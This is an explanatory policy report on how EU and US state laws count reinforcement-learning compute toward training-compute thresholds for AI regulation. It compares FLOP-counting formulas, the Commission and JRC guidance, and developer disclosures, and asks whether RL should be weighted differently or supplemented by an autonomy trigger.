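# Reinforcement-Learning Compute and Measured Autonomy as Triggers for AI Regulation

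## How training-compute thresholds work and where reinforcement learning comes in

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on an AI model's developer once training the model takes more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have one. Lawmakers use it to identify the few models that might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Most of the duties involve disclosure and assessment, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents.

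Lawmakers set the compute thresholds when almost all training compute went into pretraining. Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share and seems to add more capability per operation. This raises the question of whether the rules should count it differently or measure something other than compute.

### The operations and the stages of training

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into a model's final parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The EU's AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, has a slightly wider definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measures a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article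 in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days and 10^26 after about 290.

Training starts with pre-training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has absorbed a lot of knowledge, but it mostly just continues text. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL).

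A typical RL task consists of a computer program with a bug and twenty automatic tests that a correct program would pass. The model makes eight attempts at a repair, each called a rollout. A scorer runs the tests and gives 1 to an attempt that passes all of them and 0 to any other. If three attempts pass, the average score is 0.375. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.625 for the three attempts that passed and −0.375 for the five that failed. It then changes the model's parameters to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. Unlike fine-tuning on examples, this process doesn't show the model a correct repair. RL compute is the FLOP used to generate the rollouts, score them and update the model.

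### What a threshold is for

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends the threshold as an initial filter that regulators use to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments then inform the choice of precautions. Passing 10^25 FLOP doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and on this view the threshold alone should never determine which safeguards a developer needs.

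*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI-policy newsletter Transformer, gives the practical reason for having a filter. It was a reply to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and had questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. The article argues that regulators learn the actual risks by testing, but that tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and requiring them of every new model would crush start-ups. Regulators therefore need an inexpensive way to choose which models to test. That seems right, but it means a lot depends on the filter, because a model that falls below the threshold may never be tested.

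Defenders of training compute claim four properties for it.

Training compute tracks capability. As compute rises, a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Ability at concrete tasks also rises, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The researcher Sara Hooker goes further, arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports.

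A developer can also know a model's training compute before release, and roughly before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. This is the basis for a recital of the AI Act under which developers are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after deployment, which is too late according to Transformer.

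The third property of training compute is that outsiders can check it. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so the suppliers of the chips and power have records of it. According to Transformer, secret training is very unlikely because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government. This argument applies better to one enormous pre-training run than to RL, which a developer can spread over many smaller jobs.

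Finally, training with more compute costs more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford to reach it. The American states also limit their heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The rules at the end of 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the 10^26 figure remained in use. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that no model on the market had crossed that threshold when the order was issued. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection that roughly 30 notable models will have crossed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado sees no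 strong technical basis for any of the thresholds now in law.

| Law | Figure | Does the wording reach RL? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Through "cumulative" training computation; the article does not name RL | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Yes, by name | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Yes, by name | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
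| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Yes, by name | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can rebut the presumption, as Maldonado notes, by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so the rules can still reach a capable model trained with less compute if someone identifies it. The training total includes computation used for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, and the Act gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. RL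 fits that description but is not listed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service has since updated, dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026.

California's wording is more explicit. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, with many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The duties also apply to a developer that has only started training but intends to use that much compute. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)* gives 1 January 2026 as the date it takes effect.

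Unlike the EU, California has no power to designate a model below its compute threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definition, considering whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department would have to apply these criteria to any update meant to account for RL.

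New York reached the same definition by amending its RAISE Act in March 2026. The original act, Maldonado writes, also set a floor of $100 million in compute cost and covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The amendments removed both provisions. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's sentence on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) attributes the change to Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. The amended definition is easier to apply, but it no longer covers a small model distilled from a large one.

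Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law uses the same 10^26 figure and also counts RL compute, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly has matching language. But Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

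The European threshold is under the most pressure. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on plans for an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission then left the threshold out of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained about the omission. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026),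 which summarises press coverage of an internal note. But by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, and there is no sign of a published draft that would change it. Most of this pressure concerns how high the threshold should be, and raising it would not address the mix of operations counted toward it.

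### Every operation counts the same

All four laws add pre-training and RL compute together, counting a FLOP of each equally. Two developers could each use 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, one with 9 × 10^25 in pre-training and 0.5 × 10^25 in RL, and the other with an almost even split. Both totals would fall below the American threshold, so neither developer would have obligations under it, despite the different splits. Treating them the same would be fine if the two kinds of operation added equal amounts of capability.

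Training-compute totals probably don't reflect how much capability reinforcement learning (RL) adds. In a joint post, the research organisation Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had additional training in reasoning, including RL. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Adding that proportion to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would bring its legal total to at most 9.9 × 10^25, still below a threshold of 10^26. The writers thought that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

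The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. OpenAI has not published the compute figures or confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI labels both as best guesses. Part of the gain also comes from the extra computation o1-high uses when answering, which no training total would include, however it is weighted. The writers add that reasoning training works this well only on top of a strong pre-trained model.

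Simple totals of training compute have other gaps. Distillation lets a developer build a capable model with little computation, and the total usually excludes the computation that went into the teacher model. Ansari also finds that the EU's threshold, like the revoked American one, does not cover computation used when the model is run.

Three changes would address RL specifically. An RL weight would multiply RL compute by a factor w before adding it to the rest, so with w = 5, 10^25 FLOP of RL would count as 5 × 10^25. A post-training threshold would set a FLOP threshold for post-training alone, regardless of how much compute the developer had used for pre-training. An autonomy trigger would impose duties, regardless of compute, once a model could complete tasks above a set length without help, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. Only the autonomy trigger could also cover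 a model that became strong through distillation.

These ideas have some support, but most of it is unspecific. Epoch AI and its co-writers call for research into better compute metrics and for evaluations alongside them, and they also suggest regulating organisations instead of models. They don't propose a weight, and Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute use the unweighted sum. Transformer suggests in a single sentence that regulators could also consider RL compute, or even the compute used at inference, when a model answers. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which comes closer to an autonomy trigger. The most concrete proposals are for the separate limit. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25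 FLOP, and the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, includes a limit on post-training in its draft international agreement.

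## Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning

Developers need a way to count RL compute before a rule can weight or limit it, and they need one for the unweighted totals in current law too. California's statute names reinforcement learning, but that doesn't specify which of the several kinds of computation in an RL step count toward the total. Which ones are counted can determine whether the law applies to a model near a threshold.

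### The cost of one step

Researchers estimate the compute used in an RL step from N, the number of active parameters in the model, and T, the number of tokens in the rollouts. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them.

A model generates each token with a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token. Generating all the rollouts, which contain T tokens in total, therefore takes about 2NT FLOP.

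Updating the model takes more compute than generating the rollouts. The training program runs the finished rollouts through the model again, which takes another 2NT. It then runs a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4NT and brings the update to 6NT. Pre-training makes the same two passes over existing text, so it also takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. RL has to generate its text first, which raises the total to 8NT.

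Many developers also run a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The training program compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token and penalises the trained model for drifting too far from the reference model. The reference model only reads the rollouts, so it adds one forward pass, or 2NT. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a total of 10NT with a reference model and 8NT without one.

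The compute needed for scoring depends on the task. Running twenty automatic tests on a repaired program takes almost no FLOP by comparison. A legal memo has no such tests, so developers often have a second language model judge it. A judge with M active parameters uses about 2M FLOP for each token it reads or writes. If it is as large as the trained model and reads every rollout once, it adds another 2NT FLOP.

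Researchers don't agree on which of these parts to include, and the formulas in the papers below differ by up to a factor of two. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6NT, with no term for generation. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 8NT, as does *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), which counts prompt tokens as well as response tokens. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 10NT, or 12NT if the training program makes a separate pass to compute the probability the model gave each token before the update. *sGPO* (2026) lists parts that add up to 10NT, mentions overhead, and then uses 12NT in its total.

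The number of rollouts cannot replace these formulas. *Evaluation and Restoration* compares the common method of subtracting the average score with evolution strategies, which try random parameter changes and need no backward pass. Evolution strategies used 90,000 rollouts per run, compared with 19,200 for the common method. The common method still took 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations, because its rollouts were longer and each token used five times as much compute.

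The sums above assume that the developer trains once on every generated token. In practice, some rollouts go unused. If all eight attempts at a task pass, every score equals the average, which leaves no difference for the model to learn from, so the developer may skip the update. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) accounts for this by counting sampled and updated tokens separately, at 2N FLOP per sampled token and 6N per updated token. It also counts the failed attempts when a developer samples repeatedly to get one correct solution. If a model generates four tokens for every one it trains on, then for each token trained on, generation uses 8 FLOP per parameter and the update uses 6. Counting only updates would miss 57% of the total.

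### A model close to the European threshold

For example, a developer might pre-train a model with 10^11 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then runs RL on 1.5 × 10^12 rollout tokens. The number of active parameters times the number of rollout tokens (NT) is 1.5 × 10^23, and the total compute depends on the formula used to count RL.

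| Operations counted in RL | Formula | RL compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6NT | 0.90 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 9% |
| Updates and generation | 8NT | 1.20 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 12% |
| The same, with a reference model | 10NT | 1.50 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 14% |
| The same, with a further forward pass | 12NT | 1.80 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | 17% |

The model is 1% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if only updates are counted, and 2% above it if generation is counted too. A difference this small would be irrelevant for a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But a developer that wants to stay under a threshold has a reason to plan for a total just below it, and the choice of formula can then determine whether the model crosses it.

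### What the Commission tells developers to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on training compute. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". That includes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. It also includes the forward passes that generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten.

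The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but rollouts seem to fit the rule for two reasons. They contribute to the model's capabilities, and they are synthetic data that the developer normally keeps private. On this reading, the compute used to generate rollouts counts, even for rollouts the developer throws away, and the example model is above the threshold.

The annex's own formula, however, leaves out generation. For some large dense language models, the Commission allows the approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Applied to the example's 1.65 × 10^13 tokens of pre-training and RL together, it gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure for updates alone. The formula assumes a backward pass for every forward pass, which is true of pre-training but not of RL. The more general version is also unclear, because the text tells developers to multiply the operations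 in a full pass (forward and backward together) by the number of full passes, while the equation printed below it uses the number of forward passes. An RL developer who followed the equation literally would count generation at the full 6N and get a total of 12NT.

A developer can use any method whose result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, but it must document its assumptions. For a reported 9.9 × 10^24, this allows a true figure as high as 1.29 × 10^25. The Commission presumably meant the margin to cover honest uncertainty, for instance about a run that hasn't finished, so a developer that knowingly left out generation would have a weaker defence. Still, the Commission would find it difficult to fault a developer over the gap between the two counts in the example, which is about 3% and well within the margin.

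### The framework written for the Joint Research Centre

In 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published a separate proposal by four outside experts, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla. It doesn't represent the Commission's position. Like the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, it is called *Training Compute Thresholds*.

Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. In doubtful cases, they would count computation if it either updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. RL rollouts meet the second criterion because the model that generates them changes after every update.

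AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why counts of RL compute include more than training updates. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Generation accounts for a much smaller share of RL compute in the formulas above, but that share would grow if developers had their models search through many possible answers before training on one.

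Under the framework, developers would give two estimates of compute. One multiplies parameters by tokens, and the other is based on the chips used and how long they ran. The official figure would be the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product. In 23 comparisons from Epoch AI's data, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the authors calculate that taking the mean cuts this to about 1.18.

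An annex to the study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower when the estimates differ. Suppose a developer's estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by the typical factor of 1.4. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, so the model would be above the threshold under the main text and below it under the annex.

Under the framework, developers could also leave operations out of detailed tracking if those operations together make up less than 20% of total training compute. The authority could still require a developer to count any technique explicitly. Erben and colleagues chose 20% by rounding up the error that remains after averaging, and they argue that thresholds distinguish between orders of magnitude anyway.

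In the worked example, RL is about 12% of the total, so the developer could leave it untracked unless the authority asked. The parameter-based estimate would then cover only pre-training, at 9 × 10^24. The hardware-based estimate would still include RL, because it counts all computation run on the chips. If the hardware-based estimate were exactly right, at 1.02 × 10^25, the geometric mean of the two would be 9.58 × 10^24, and the model would fall below the threshold. If the developer had included RL in the parameter-based estimate, even at 6NT, the mean would be 1.005 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

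The exemption seems reasonable for a model far from the threshold, where no plausible error would change the outcome. Near the threshold it is generous, because a developer whose tracked compute came to just under 10^25 could have used almost 2.5 × 10^24 more on RL, for a total of nearly 1.25 × 10^25. The study cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, which would put one of the best-documented reasoning models right at the exemption's limit. The study also acknowledges that its authors have little insight into how RL for reasoning works and need more technical detail to give definitive guidance.

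### Judges, failures, synthetic data and teachers

The Commission and the JRC authors agree on most of pre-training. They differ more on the computation that surrounds an RL run.

| Item | Commission guidelines | JRC study |
|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model | Left out | Left out, unless the two models train each other |
| Scoring rollouts with a model | Not listed, but seems to fall under the general rule | Counts if the scores depend on the current model |
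| Samples generated and thrown away | Count, unless the data is public or the experiment failed | Left out if no update uses them |
| Abandoned training runs | Left out if they only taught the developer something | Left out |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Left out |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Left out |

Some developers score a model's answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate them. The Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train the reward model. The JRC authors would count that compute only if the reward model and the main model learn from each other. If the reward model stays frozen, they would count only the compute used for scoring. The JRC approach seems better suited to RL, because a developer can repeatedly retrain the reward model on the main model's latest answers, which makes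 that training part of the run.

Discarded work is harder to classify. The Commission leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. If a developer starts five RL runs from the same pre-trained model and releases the best, the other four contribute no parameters, and the JRC paper would exclude them. But choosing one run from five resembles choosing ten samples from 100, and the Commission counts all 100 samples. Neither document settles whether the four runs should be treated as failed experiments or as discarded samples. If the developer instead averages the five models' parameters, both documents count all five runs.

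The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists generating it among the activities whose compute counts toward the total. The JRC paper acknowledges this but recommends excluding that compute when the data is reusable, because a developer can store the data and train different models on it. It adds that auditors would struggle to tell which model generated a dataset, and that a developer who buys data should get the same count as one who generates it in-house. These are good practical reasons, but the recommendation contradicts the recital, which the Commission follows for private data.

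The exclusion also makes the boundary of RL harder to draw. A developer could have its model write 1.5 × 10^12 tokens of attempted solutions, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. These operations resemble those of an RL step, but the JRC's case study of Tülu, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, classifies responses that the model itself had generated as reusable data, which the JRC leaves out. RL differs because the model changes with every update and must generate new rollouts instead of reusing old ones, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A developer that generated larger batches and updated less often would move gradually from RL to generating reusable data, and the two questions in the JRC framework don't define the boundary between them.

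Teacher models raise a similar problem. In distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and the JRC authors do the same if the teacher stays frozen. The Commission counts the teacher's forward passes when they generate private data. The JRC authors would count them when the teacher supplies its full probabilities for the student to learn from, but not when it only writes reusable text, though they list distillation among their unresolved questions. If the teacher belongs to another company and runs behind a paid interface, the developer may not know how much compute the teacher used. *Evaluation and Restoration* leaves its judge's calls out of the compute total and reports that their billed cost was also unavailable.

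### Counting from the hardware

The Commission's other method estimates compute from hardware use rather than from formulas for each operation. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieved. All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. A chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that generates rollouts in 8-bit has to use the higher peak speed for that part.

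Utilisation is the difficult term to estimate because a model generates its rollouts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *Rollout Efficiency* finds that generation can take up most of the time in an RL step, although it accounts for only a quarter of the operations in the 8NT formula.

Suppose the chips run at 5% of peak while generating and at 40% while updating. Generation then takes 73% of the time, and average utilisation is about 15%. A developer that assumed 40% utilisation for the whole step would overstate RL compute by a factor of 2.75. In the worked example, that error alone would add 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026) likewise attributes low utilisation in post-training to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation and small batches. It compares a compute total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP with the EU threshold.

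*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of RL compute under the Commission's method. Thomson-1.0-Large is a model for legal, tax and journalistic work from the information company Thomson Reuters. The team started from Qwen3.5-397B, whose parameters anyone can download, and continued its pre-training on new data. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, a technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finished with two stages of RL. In both RL stages, 32 chips were reserved for running language models that judged the rollouts.

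| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| DPO, two stages | 64 | 16 | 66% | 0.05 × 10^23 |
| RL stage 1, training | 208 | 64 | 35% | 0.376 × 10^23 |
| RL stage 1, judging | 32 | 64 | 35% | 0.058 × 10^23 |
| RL stage 2, training | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
| RL stage 2, judging | 32 | 137 | 56% | 0.20 × 10^23 |
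| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

RL used about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 44% of the total, well above the 20% limit for the JRC's exemption. Its share of chip-hours is higher, about 57%, because the chips ran at a lower fraction of their peak speed during RL. The judges account for about 13% of RL compute. For the smaller Thomson model they account for about 21%, because its run used the same 32 judging chips but fewer training chips. A rule that left out scoring would therefore miss a larger share of the smaller model's RL compute.

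These figures are less exact than they look in the table. Chen and colleagues took the large model's utilisation from measurements on the small one, which varied widely: 35% ± 16.5 percentage points in RL stage 1 and 56% ± 19 in stage 2. RL compute would be about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation in both stages were at the bottom of these ranges, and about 2.8 × 10^23 if it were at the top. They also report that their total is about 2.2 times what a uniform utilisation of 30% would have given. Estimates based on two defensible assumptions can therefore differ by far more than the Commission's 30% margin.

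The 85% for continued pre-training looks high as well. The JRC study gives 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models. Perhaps the 85% is the share of time the chips were busy, which can be much higher than the share of peak arithmetic they achieved. In that case the total is too high and RL's share of it is uncertain. A second estimate from parameters and tokens would help settle this, but the paper gives only the formula for one. It also doesn't list rollout generation separately, so readers can't tell how the RL compute divides between generation and updates.

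The largest omission from the total that Chen and colleagues report is the pre-training of Qwen3.5, the starting model. Under the Commission's annex, developers who build on existing parameters should include the compute used to train them, although other parts of the guidelines deal separately with companies that modify someone else's model. The model's full name, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, indicates 17 billion active parameters. If its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the largest dataset among the Commission's examples, pre-training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the reported total. Thomson's cumulative compute would still be below 10^25 FLOP, but RL's share of it would fall from 44% to about 5%, too low to be tracked under the JRC framework.

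## What more reinforcement learning does to capability, autonomy and misbehaviour

An RL weight or a separate post-training threshold makes sense only if RL is a large enough part of training to matter and does something that pre-training doesn't. Few developers publish RL's share of training, and the most widely cited figure is probably too high.

### RL's share of training compute

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI and its co-authors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for all of the chat model's training, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2%. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the JRC study *Training Compute Thresholds* puts supervised fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute, but this estimate relies on a guessed batch size.

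Reasoning models raised reinforcement learning's share of training compute. The JRC study's figure for R1, about 20%, comes from an estimate that Epoch AI also uses, of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for about 2 trillion generated tokens. That is 20% of pre-training compute, or 17% of the total.

Figures that DeepSeek published later indicate that RL's share was probably much smaller than this estimate, although R1 is the best-known example of a large share. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 147,000 chip-hours of RL for R1 against 2.8 million for pre-training, or about 5%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail for a second check on R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained with RL alone after pre-training. That run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, each capped at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and at 65,536 for the last 2,200 steps. Even if every rollout had reached the cap,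 the run would have produced 0.21 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the number in the estimate. At the estimate's rate of 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of pre-training compute.

RL compute then grew quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI and its co-writers estimate that compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that showed RL compute about equal to pre-training compute. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

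Some of the highest shares for 2026 models come from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the compute for that later model goes into "additional training and RL". RL's share is lower if "additional training" includes continued pre-training, which Cursor used for the previous version. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer that starts from someone else's model can use nearly all its compute on later training, so Cursor's shares may not be typical.

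Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the cost of RL but not its share of training compute. RL for the larger Pro version cost $2.6 million, with 43.8% spent on generating rollouts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. Pro has 42 billion active parameters, and Xiaomi pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek got about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar when it pre-trained V3. At that rate, Xiaomi's RL run would have used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the combined compute for pre-training and RL.

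This is a rough estimate. Chips do fewer operations per hour during RL, which would make the true figure lower, while newer chips do more per dollar, which would make it higher. The estimate also leaves out a middle stage of training, whose size Xiaomi doesn't give. Without that stage, the total is about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close enough to the EU's threshold that including the stage could put the model over it.

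The growth since DeepSeek's R1-Zero is clearer when measured in tokens. Xiaomi trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, so fewer than 80 steps would match the maximum number of tokens that the whole R1-Zero run could have generated.

Outsiders have to make estimates like these because most developers disclose little. The JRC paper found that, of the companies with reasoning models at the time, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or compute. Ord notes that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its charts of o1's RL compute.

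### What the extra compute buys

R1-Zero shows the effect of RL unusually clearly, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the pre-trained model, without supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the RL run. Epoch AI and its co-writers cite slightly different figures, 10% at the start and 71% after 8,000 steps. They called the gain transformative for RL that they believed used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If the true proportion was nearer 2%, RL improved accuracy even more per operation than they thought.

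More recent models have also gained from RL. MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, between the start and end of its RL run, and the smaller Flash version rose from 48.7 to 65.7 at a cost of $0.9 million. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 also suggests that RL improves performance. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and so got 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. The shared base is unconfirmed, even for o1.

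Ord's analysis of the same OpenAI models is much less favourable to RL. When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts of AIME scores against RL compute and against inference compute. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fits this slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

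Both views can be right, because RL started from so little compute that even large multiples of it were still small. The table applies Ord's slope, about 15 points for every tenfold increase, to an imaginary model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. The starting score of 35% is arbitrary.

| RL compute (FLOP) | Total training compute (FLOP) | Score | Extra RL FLOP per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
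| 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 | 35% | |
| 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 50% | 6 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 65% | 6 × 10^23 |
| 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 80% | 6 × 10^24 |

Gaining the first 15 points increases total compute by 9%, while gaining the last 15 takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the compute used in pre-training.

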